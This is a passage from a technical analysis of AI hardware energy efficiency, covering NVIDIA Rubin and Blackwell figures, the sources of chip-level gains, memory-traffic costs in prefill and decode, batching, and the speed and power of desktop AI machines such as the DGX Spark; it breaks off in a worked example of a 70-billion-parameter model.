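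FP8 is the fairest comparison, since both chips were built for it. The gain in FP8 performance per watt is 28 to 36% a year, close to the rate Pilz and colleagues found for whole installations. Comparing the narrowest format on each chip, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin, gives a gain of 5.4 to 6.9 times, or more than 50% a year. Part of that gain comes from FP4's lower precision.

The numbers are lower for a full machine. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's guide, puts a rack of 72 Rubin chips at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts. The rack performs 2,520 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, so it delivers 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Lenovo Press gives 135 kilowatts for the equivalent rack of Blackwell Ultra chips, or 8 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which makes the Rubin rack 1.4 to 1.7 times as efficient. NVIDIA also describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J.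 A 500-watt desktop as efficient as the Rubin rack would still be 150 to 180 times short of one exaFLOP/s.

### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

NVIDIA reports much faster gains for its own chips. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the speed of single chips at inference, which means running a trained model. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 performed 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times more in ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, added Blackwell, at 20,000 trillion. Both talks split the gain into factors that multiply together.

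| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger chip | – | 2 times |
| Product | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

These are gains in speed. Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250 times over twelve years, so the chip's power must have risen about fourfold. Doubling the silicon, for instance, doubles the speed and roughly doubles the power.

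A 1,250-fold gain in twelve years is 81% a year, a pace that would deliver the 210-fold gain in nine years, just before 2036. But most of the 1,250-fold gain came from changing what counts as an operation. Removing the factors for number format and sparsity (32 × 2) leaves a gain of about 20 times in twelve years, or 28% a year, which is within the range of the statistical estimates. This calculation is rough because a change that multiplies speed by some factor doesn't improve energy efficiency by exactly the same factor. Still, an exascale desktop by 2036 seems to depend on whether chip designers can repeat the gains from number format and sparsity as well as the ordinary ones.

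### Narrower numbers

A narrower format saves energy mostly in multiplication. A digital multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adding up the rows. Two 32-bit integers produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while two 8-bit integers produce 64. The circuit needs roughly one small adder for each product, so energy grows with about the square of the number of bits.

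Dally reproduces measurements by Mark Horowitz of Stanford for an older manufacturing process, in which a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The ratio of 15.5 is close to the predicted 16. An addition needs only one small adder per bit, so its energy falls less, from 0.1 picojoules to 0.03.

The same rule applies to floating-point numbers, but only to their mantissas, because the circuit adds the exponents. Each mantissa also has a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so FP16 multiplies 11 bits by 11, which makes 121 one-bit products. FP8 with three stored mantissa bits makes 16, and FP4 makes 4.

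On this count an FP4 multiplication should take about a thirtieth of the energy of an FP16 one, yet Rubin's rated speed is only about nine times higher in FP4. The energy used for other steps shrinks more slowly. The running total has to keep many more bits than the numbers going into it, or small products would be lost to rounding, so halving the inputs' width does not cut the energy of addition by a factor of four. The energy to move numbers around the chip falls only in proportion to their width. Dally's factors show the same slowdown. Going from 32 bits to 8 brought a 16-fold gain, the square of the reduction in width, while going from 8 to 4 brought only another factor of 2.

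Halving the number of bits again would probably at most double performance per watt. Only one more halving would then be possible, because a number can't have fewer than one bit. Even if models worked with one-bit arithmetic throughout, the total gain from here would be about a factor of four.

### Accuracy at and below four bits

Running models in FP4 already works, with the losses of one to three percentage points described earlier. Training is harder because it depends on many small corrections to the model, which a coarse format can round away. NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored almost the same as an FP8 version. They kept some sensitive layers in a wider format.

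NVIDIA does not yet assume FP4 for all training, even in its marketing. NVIDIA's datasheet lists Rubin at 35 petaFLOP/s for FP4 training, but the company's projected training times for two large language models, GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, use FP8. Habit may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely.

There is less evidence that models stay accurate below four bits. Microsoft's BitNet, a 2-billion-parameter model from 2025, restricts its weights to −1, 0 and 1, and performs about as well as ordinary models of its size. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it, so the chip doesn't need a multiplier for this step. But the values that the weights multiply still have eight bits, and the chip still has to add them up and move them. BitNet is also tiny by current standards, and a trillion-parameter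 model might not stay accurate with such weights.

Better number formats could reduce the error that comes from using few bits. Dally compares three ways to represent a number's size in four bits, ignoring its sign. Evenly spaced integers have a worst-case error of 33%, because 1.5 must round to 1 or 2. A floating-point format reduces this to 13%, and a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one below, reduces it to 9%. Logarithmic numbers can also be multiplied by adding their logarithms. But adding the numbers themselves is awkward, and matrix arithmetic needs as many additions as multiplications. Dally's proposed circuit groups the products by the fractional part of their logarithms, adds up each group, and converts only the totals.

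Such tricks make four bits safer and might make three usable. None of them gets around the limit of one bit.

### Complex instructions

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. Dally puts the energy for this at about 30 picojoules on a GPU built with the older process. The simplest relevant instruction multiplies two FP16 numbers and adds a third. That arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times as large. The ratio is far worse on general-purpose processors. One in Dally's comparison uses 250 picojoules on an instruction whose addition takes 0.032 picojoules.

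NVIDIA reduced the share of energy spent on overhead by making each instruction do more arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results uses 6 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead. Tensor-core instructions do even more arithmetic, multiplying whole small matrices.

| Instruction | Useful energy | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 picojoules | 2,000% |
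| Four-element FP16 product | 6 picojoules | 500% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 picojoules | 22% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 picojoules | 16% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the total energy for a given amount of useful arithmetic falls from 21 units to 1.16, an 18-fold saving. Little overhead is left, and removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.16.

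These overhead percentages come from older instructions. Narrower formats could raise them again, because a 4-bit multiplication uses so little energy that the fixed 30 picojoules of overhead becomes a larger share of the total. NVIDIA has to keep widening its tensor cores just to hold that share down. Rubin's tensor cores do 32,768 FP4 multiply-adds per clock cycle in each processing block.

### Which gains remain

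Sparsity, the skipping of zeros, contributed a factor of two to Dally's total, so without it the thousandfold gain in speed is about 500-fold. Most users gained very little from it. Chu and colleagues report that programmers "basically ignored" it because forcing half the numbers to zero reduced accuracy too much. AMD removed the feature for its narrowest number formats to save chip area.

NVIDIA is trying a new kind of sparsity in Rubin, which it rates at 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 35 without. Chu and colleagues describe circuits that find zeros in the data as it passes and remove them without changing any other value. The speed then depends on how many zeros a model produces, and they note that many engineers expect the 50-petaFLOP/s figure to be marketing. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA later described the chip as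 also skipping values near zero. That would make 50 petaFLOP/s easier to reach but changes the calculation slightly. In NVIDIA's tests, accuracy stayed close to that of dense arithmetic. A gain of up to 1.4 times is plausible, and users can switch the feature on without retraining their models, whereas the old version often required retraining.

Improvements in the manufacturing process contributed a threefold gain in performance per watt over twelve years, or just under 10% a year. Of the sources listed, only this one still produces new gains, though slowly. At the same pace, it would contribute a further gain of about 2.5 times by 2036.

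| Source | Possible further gain per joule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 2 to 4 times | Models work at two bits or one |
| Complex instructions | 1.16 times | Overhead falls to zero |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times in ten years | The past pace continues |
| Sparsity | up to 2 times | Half the numbers can be skipped |
| Larger chips | none | – |

Multiplied together, these come to between 12 and 23 times, assuming nearly everything goes well. Dally is only a little more optimistic. He expects another 10 times from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, which with the process gain makes about 25 times, compared with the target of 210. He also expects 10 to 100 times from more efficient models, which would help a desktop run capable AI but would not bring it closer to an exaFLOP/s.

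Lowering the voltage could also save energy, since switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Dally presents a small NVIDIA test chip for 4-bit arithmetic that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Each switch should take about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest. At 0.46 volts, and with half the input values at zero, the chip reaches 9.6 × 10^13 operations per joule, five or six times Rubin's figure. The test chip's figure excludes main memory, which uses a large amount of energy in a complete machine.

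But transistors switch slowly at low voltage. The chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and at the slowest speed its 1,024 multipliers do about 3 × 10^11 operations per second. An exaFLOP/s would take around 3.2 million copies. Each is 0.153 square millimetres, so together they would cover half a square metre of silicon, equivalent to more than 550 of the largest chips that a lithography machine can print in one piece. They would also draw about 10 kilowatts, 21 times the 500-watt budget, even though the design is built for efficiency and contains little besides arithmetic circuits.

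### Tokens per megawatt

NVIDIA's recent efficiency claims are far larger than any of these figures. NVIDIA advertises up to 10 times more tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack than from a rack of the first Blackwell chips. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, raises this to up to 30 times, compared with Blackwell Ultra, on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. The Rubin rack's rated FP4 arithmetic per watt is only 1.4 to 1.7 times Blackwell Ultra's, so nearly all of the claimed gain must come from something other than rated arithmetic efficiency.

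Much of the improvement per watt comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy. A language model first reads the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). During decode, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every step. One fetch can serve a hundred users at once, but with only two users, most of the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. An operator can therefore serve many users slowly at low energy per token, or a few users quickly at high energy per token.

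Because of this trade-off, a new machine's advantage over an old one depends heavily on the speed each user gets. Suppose an old rack can serve 300 users at 50 tokens per second, but only 2 users at 200 tokens per second, which is close to its limit. A new rack on the same power serves 900 users at the lower speed and 60 at the higher one, which is 3 times as many and 30 times as many. These numbers are invented, but NVIDIA's results follow the same pattern. ServeTheHome reports that the advantage rises from 10 times to 30 as the speed per user increases, so "up to 30x" describes the most favourable speeds.

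Koparkar lists the techniques behind the result. Separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode, so each group can run at its best setting. The system stores its earlier work on a conversation and sends each new request to the chips that already hold the relevant part. Software merges many small steps into one, and 4-bit weights reduce the amount of data to fetch. These methods save a great deal of electricity by cutting waste, but they don't lower the energy of a multiplication. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on monitoring AI hardware, also says that splitting prefill and decode lets chips get more done with no change in their peak FLOP/s.

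The comparisons also aren't always like for like. One of NVIDIA's 10-times charts compares projected results for Rubin with sparsity to results for Blackwell without it. Koparkar's 30-times figure comes from NVIDIA's own measurements on finished chips. SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed those measurements when she published the figure.

An outside estimate is much lower. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index puts Rubin at about 2.2 times Blackwell Ultra per chip for work by AI agents. Allowing for Rubin's higher power, that is roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times per watt, about the same as the gain in rated arithmetic. But the index ignores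 differences in software, the source of many of NVIDIA's gains, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Blackwell Ultra reached only half the predicted throughput. Rubin's true advantage in ordinary use probably lies between the two estimates.

A desktop computer would benefit less than a data centre does, because part of NVIDIA's gain depends on very fast links between 72 chips and on combining requests from many users. The gains from stored conversations and 4-bit weights would carry over to a single machine. But a desktop usually serves one person, so each fetch of the weights produces a token for only one conversation, and adding more FLOP/s would mostly add arithmetic units that are idle while data arrives from memory.

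## The energy cost of moving data

Fetching a number from memory usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. The best-known figures, from Horowitz (2014), *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, are for 45-nanometre chips running at 0.9 volts.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Energy per bit read |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | – |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | – |
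| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | – |
| Reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory | 10 | 0.16 |
| Reading 64 bits from a 32-kilobyte on-chip memory | 20 | 0.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from a 1-megabyte on-chip memory | 100 | 1.6 |
| Reading 64 bits from main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 | 20 to 41 |

Reading one 16-bit input from main memory takes 325 to 650 picojoules, enough energy for 220 to 430 FP16 multiply-adds.

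The on-chip memories in the table are SRAM, which stores each bit in a few transistors. Main memory is DRAM, which sits on separate chips and stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. For both, according to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), switching a memory cell takes not much more energy than switching a logic circuit, and most of the energy goes to carrying data between the cell and the outside of the memory. Larger memories have longer wires, so a read from a one-megabyte memory takes ten times the energy of a read from an eight-kilobyte memory. Data from DRAM also has to move between chips, which takes additional energy.

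Newer hardware uses less energy for all of these steps. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a paper from Epoch AI, collects estimates of about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation, 0.6 for moving one bit across a chip, and 5 for reading one bit from DRAM. By these estimates, a 16-bit read from DRAM uses as much energy as about 270 multiply-adds. The ratio has barely changed since Horowitz's table.

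AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips next to the processor. Micron advertises its HBM4 as 20% more efficient per bit than the previous generation, HBM3E. The distributor Ersa Electronics lists a further gain of 16 to 20% for the next version, HBM4E. If HBM3E takes 5 picojoules per bit, HBM4E should take about 3.5. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and in the DGX Spark, also takes several picojoules per bit. The calculations below use 5 picojoules per bit, or 40 per byte, which may be slightly too high for the newest memory.

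### Why wires have not kept up

Sending a bit along a wire means charging or discharging the wire. As Epoch AI explains, a wire on a chip has capacitance because other wires and metal surround it. Its capacitance per millimetre depends on its proportions, such as the ratio of its height to the gap between it and the next wire. Halving every dimension keeps these proportions the same, so the capacitance per millimetre doesn't change.

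A large chip is about 25 millimetres across. A wire that long has a capacitance of 5 picofarads, at one femtofarad for every five micrometres, and charging and draining it at 0.7 volts takes about 2.5 picojoules. The wire charges only when a 1 follows a 0, which happens once every four bits on average in random data, so the average energy is about 0.6 picojoules per bit, the same as the paper's figure.

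Shrinking a circuit shortens the wires between neighbouring gates, but not the wires that cross the chip, because designers have used the freed space to add more circuits and large chips are as wide as ever. Supply voltage has hardly fallen since the mid-2000s, so lower voltage has saved little energy either. Halving a wire's width and height also quadruples its resistance per millimetre, so designers have to insert amplifiers along long wires to keep signals fast, and these use energy too.

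A 500-watt exascale computer can use half a femtojoule for each operation. Moving a bit across the chip takes 1,200 times as much energy. Nearly every number would have to stay very close to the circuit that uses it, and the chip would have to perform many operations on each number it moved farther.

### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. It determines how much power the memory needs:

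memory power = (FLOP/s ÷ operations per byte) × energy per byte

At one exaFLOP/s and 40 picojoules per byte, moving data takes 40 million watts divided by the intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. A 500-watt computer would have to perform 80,000 operations per byte even if it used all its power to move data and none for arithmetic. On the same assumption, a 240-watt computer would need about 167,000 operations per byte and a 1,600-watt computer 25,000.

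Current chips are far from that. Eight stacks of HBM4 at the 2.8 terabytes per second that Micron advertises would give Rubin about 22 terabytes per second, and the chip can do 35 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, or about 1,600 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves Rubin's arithmetic units idle part of the time while data arrives. An exascale machine with the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth would use 25 kilowatts for memory alone.

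| Memory energy per bit | Memory power for one exaFLOP/s at 1,600 operations per byte | Operations per byte needed to fit 500 W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 picojoules | 25,000 W | 80,000 |
| 3.5 picojoules | 17,500 W | 56,000 |
| 1 picojoule | 5,000 W | 16,000 |
| 0.1 picojoules | 500 W | 1,600 |

Keeping Rubin's balance would thus require memory about fifty times as efficient as today's. The alternative is to perform more operations per byte, and chips have had to move in that direction for years because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found in a 2023 study of accelerators that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must do per byte to stay busy doubles roughly every five years.

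Memory also limits how much efficiency a system can gain from better arithmetic circuits. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) estimates that memory takes well over half of a system's power. Even if memory took just half, arithmetic that used no energy would only double the system's efficiency. The paper concludes that fast machines must leave their DRAM "dark", or unused, almost all the time. At 4 to 5 picojoules per bit, running Rubin's memory at full speed would take 700 to 900 of the chip's 1,800 or 2,300 watts.

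### Prefill and decode

How often a language model can reuse a byte of its weights depends on whether it is processing a prompt or generating text. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so each byte of weights supports four operations per token.

During prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to every token. A prompt of 400 tokens allows 1,600 operations per byte, enough for Rubin to run at full speed, and a prompt of 20,000 tokens allows 80,000. An exascale desktop could therefore, in principle, use its full speed to process a long report or a large body of code. The true number of operations per byte would be lower, because the chip also has to store and move intermediate values.

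Decode can't work this way. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again every time, and with one user it does only four operations per byte. If a desktop spent its entire 500 watts on memory traffic, it could move 12.5 terabytes per second, which supports

12.5 × 10^12 bytes/s × 4 operations per byte = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That is one twenty-thousandth of an exaFLOP/s, and faster arithmetic would not raise it. Wider number formats make the problem worse, since a 16-bit weight supports only one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture*, a personal essay by manishklach, estimates that decode performs about 1.6 operations per byte, a ninetieth of what NVIDIA's H200 needs to stay busy.

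Suppose a model has 100 billion 4-bit weights and uses all of them for every token. Each token requires 50 gigabytes of memory traffic, which uses 2 joules. The arithmetic takes 2 × 10^11 operations, or about 0.01 joules at Rubin's rated efficiency. Making the arithmetic 210 times more efficient would cut the energy per token by about half a percent.

A desktop could still run a large model at a useful speed while performing a tiny fraction of an exaFLOP/s. At 2 joules per token, 500 watts would produce at most 250 tokens per second, which is many times faster than people read. A real machine would produce fewer, because it also needs power for everything else.

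### Batching

Data centres get around the decode problem by batching, or processing requests from many users together. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares it to putting several passengers on one bus. Each fetch of the weights then serves every user in the batch, so a hundred users raise the intensity from 4 operations per byte to 400.

Batching can't share reads of the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. The cache stores results computed from the conversation's earlier tokens, and the chip reads it at every decode step. The table below extends the example of the 100-billion-weight model, assuming one gigabyte of cache per conversation.

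| Users at once | Reading weights (joules per token) | Reading the cache | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With a hundred users, the data centre gets 29 times as many tokens per joule as a desktop with one user, even if both have the same chip. Beyond a hundred users, reading the cache takes most of the energy, so adding more users helps little.

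Measurements on real machines show an effect of this kind. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November for Rubin systems. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929, or 61 times as many. Energy per token probably fell by a smaller factor, because a lightly loaded machine draws less power. At the higher load, each user got 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

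### Doing more with each byte

A desktop user can recover some of the data centre's advantage by choosing a model that uses fewer weights per token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. In 4-bit form, reading only those weights takes 0.74 joules of memory energy per token, compared with 13.4 joules for reading them all. The desktop still needs enough memory to hold all the weights, about 336 gigabytes.

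Sparse experts reduce the operations and the bytes needed to run capable AI by the same proportion, so the intensity stays at four and a desktop is no better able to use an exaFLOP/s. They also make batching less effective for small groups of users. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts in most layers, so two conversations usually need different ones, and adding a second user nearly doubles the traffic from the experts. Data centres need hundreds of users to keep every expert in use. According to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, much of the advantage of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks comes from spreading experts across the whole rack, and this advantage shrinks when batches are tiny.

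Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the weights. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses all at once, much as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Rejected guesses waste some arithmetic, and mtrajan points out in *Inference Blindness* that the added computation offsets part of the gain. This matters little on a single-user desktop, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. The small model's memory traffic does matter, and different guesses tend to need different experts, which adds to the traffic.

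A single person can also create a batch by running many AI agents in parallel. Twenty agents working on separate parts of a program raise the intensity from 4 to 80 operations per byte, and speculative decoding might raise it to about 240 or 270. A desktop that used 500 watts for memory traffic could then do about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 60 times as much as with one conversation but only 0.3% of an exaFLOP/s. It would take 20,000 agents to reach 80,000 operations per byte without speculative decoding.

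Agents also need a lot of memory for their caches. Artificial Analysis's benchmark for agents, for example, uses recorded coding sessions that grow past 100,000 tokens. If the caches don't fit in fast memory, the machine has to recompute them or store them elsewhere. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested storing them elsewhere on a server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips and 512 active coding sessions. Without extra storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding shared flash drives for the caches raised the output per chip 3.7 times. A desktop can have flash drives too, so this saving should carry over to someone who runs many long sessions.

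One way to reduce the energy used per read is to put more memory on the chip. Cerebras makes a 46,225-square-millimetre chip from an entire silicon wafer. The technical blog youngju.dev (2026) lists it with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, nearly a thousand times Rubin's. Its peak rate is only about six FP16 operations per byte of memory bandwidth, so its arithmetic units spend much less time waiting for data during decode.

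As a rough estimate, at Horowitz's figure of 0.16 picojoules per bit for the smallest on-chip memory, 500 watts would support about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s during single-user decode, 32 times as much as with DRAM. But SRAM takes up so much space that even the whole wafer couldn't hold the 50 gigabytes of weights in the example above. Doing the arithmetic inside the memory would avoid much of the data movement, but that approach is at an earlier stage of development.

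Stacked memory offers smaller gains because HBM already uses many of the available energy-saving techniques. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes more than a thousand wires between each HBM3E stack and the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. To save energy and time, manufacturers place the stack right against the processor's edge, where space is limited. HBM4 doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits and more than doubles the bandwidth. If moving each byte still takes nearly as much energy as before, using the extra bandwidth raises the memory's power draw.

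### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, a Blackwell Ultra chip in a 72-chip rack has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though it does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It draws about twice the power, so its rated 8-bit efficiency is about 1.25 times the H100's, while its estimated capacity per watt is about 12 times as high. The same chip has 1.9 times more capacity in a 72-chip rack than in a server that links eight.

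The clearest evidence that memory matters comes from the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory and higher bandwidth. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell Ultra scores 8 times as high as the H200 on the index. Its 25-fold advantage over the H100 therefore implies that better memory alone made the H200 about three times as capable as the H100.

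These figures are modelled, and Blackwell Ultra's real throughput fell well short of them, but measurements also show a large gap between generations. In *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Mujtaba reports a 20-fold advantage for Blackwell Ultra over the H200's generation on the Artificial Analysis benchmark.

Counting FLOP/s also understates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity but only half of the arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the improvement from the H200's generation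 to Blackwell was unusually large.

The index assumes that many requests share each chip, so it overstates what the same hardware would do for one person at a desk.

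## Desktop AI machines and the models they run

### The machines on sale

Desktop computers built for AI are on sale, though none comes close to an exaFLOP/s. NVIDIA sells the small DGX Spark and the much larger DGX Station. Some people instead run models on a gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, or on Apple's Mac Studio.

The Spark's advertised petaFLOP/s is for sparse computation, as StorageReview also notes, so its dense FP4 rate is about half that. It has 128 gigabytes of memory at 273 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*. The Station has one Blackwell Ultra chip. NVIDIA lists the machine's memory as 252 gigabytes of HBM3e at 7.1 terabytes per second and 496 gigabytes of LPDDR5X at 396 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA originally planned 288 gigabytes of HBM3e. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) infers that NVIDIA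 is using salvaged chips with seven of their eight memory stacks working.

NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at about 3.35 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, or 1.7 without, and the card alone can draw 575 watts. Among machines without NVIDIA chips, the strongest candidate is the Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra, which reached buyers in September 2026. iClarified (2026) lists it with up to 512 gigabytes of memory at 1.2 terabytes per second. Apple doesn't publish an FP4 rate for it, but claims up to 4.3 times faster AI performance than the previous generation, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra*. That relative figure can't be used to calculate FLOP/J.

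| Machine | Maximum power | Dense FP4 (FLOP/s) | Memory | US price | FLOP/J | Gap to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 240 W | 5 × 10^14 | 128 GB | $4,699 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 960 times |
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 575 W | 1.7 × 10^15 | 32 GB | about $5,000 | 2.9 × 10^12 | 690 times |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | – | no published rate | 96 to 512 GB | from $5,499 | – | – |
| DGX Station | 1,600 W | 1.5 × 10^16 | 252 + 496 GB | from about $175,000 | 9.4 × 10^12 | 210 times |

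The last column compares each machine with the 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J needed for an exaFLOP/s on 500 watts. The Spark is the least efficient, partly because its 240 watts include 100 for networking, storage and attached devices. Counting only the 140 watts for its main chip raises its efficiency to 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, still less than half the Station's.

The gap is smaller if a 1,600-watt machine is acceptable, since a Station would need to be only 67 times faster at the same power. Matching that speed today would take 67 Stations, which would draw 107 kilowatts and cost nearly $12 million. About 600 gaming cards would do the same for $3 million, not counting the computers needed to run them, but would draw 340 kilowatts.

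Prices have been rising, mainly because AI data centres are buying so much of the world's memory production. In February, NVIDIA raised the price of the Spark from $3,999 to $4,699, citing memory supply (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). The Next Web found one Asus version of the RTX 5090 at $4,982, nearly 2.5 times the launch price of NVIDIA's own card. In March, ServeTheHome heard prices of roughly $100,000 to $125,000 for the Station, and Dell later listed its version from $175,497. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the three big memory makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Better FLOP/J would make an exascale machine fit on a desk, but few people could afford one at close to the Station's price.

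### Measured speed and power

The efficiencies in the table are theoretical speed divided by maximum power, and the Spark reaches neither in ordinary use. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review The GB10 Machine is so Freaking Cool* reports that it drew 40 to 45 watts when idle, 60 to 90 watts in many language-model workloads, and just under 200 watts under full load. *First look at the DGX Spark* reports a maximum of 70 watts.

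The power draw is low mostly because the arithmetic units are waiting for data. Several testers have run gpt-oss-120b, an open mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It takes up 65 gigabytes and uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token.

| Tester | Reading the prompt (tokens per second) | Writing the answer (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,725 | 55 |
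| Ollama | 1,169 | 41 |
| *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* | 1,159 | 41 |
| *First look at the DGX Spark* | – | 30 to 40 |

NVIDIA got the best results, but it ran the model in llama.cpp, while the other three used Ollama, a program for running models at home. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* and *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) agree almost exactly, so their figures are probably close to what a typical owner would get.

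At two operations per parameter, writing 41 tokens per second takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the Spark's dense rating. Reading the prompt at 1,169 tokens per second takes about 2.4% of the rating. Models that use all their weights for every token use much more of the rating when reading prompts. In NVIDIA's tests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 read prompts at 5,929 tokens per second, which takes about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of the dense rating and a sixth of the advertised petaFLOP/s. If the machine drew 200 watts during this test, it delivered about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/J, and the target is 2,400 times higher instead of 960 times.

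The Spark uses 1.5 to 2.2 joules per token to write an answer with gpt-oss-120b, if it draws 60 to 90 watts and writes 41 tokens per second. It would use about half of that energy even if idle. Tom's Hardware measured about the same energy per token on the Spark and on a machine with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 at the start of a conversation, but found the Spark much faster at processing prompts. The Spark's faster arithmetic shortens the wait for an answer but does little to reduce the energy used to write it.

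Memory capacity can matter more than speed or efficiency. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* also ran the model on an older gaming card, the RTX 4080, which has too little memory to hold it, so the computer ran 78% of the model on its ordinary processor. Output fell to 12 tokens per second. A Mac Studio started at 34 tokens per second but slowed to 6 in one test as the conversation grew.

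### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a Spark runs a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 35 gigabytes. The machine has to read all of them for each token it writes, so its top speed is

273 GB/s ÷ 35 GB per token = 7.8 tokens per second

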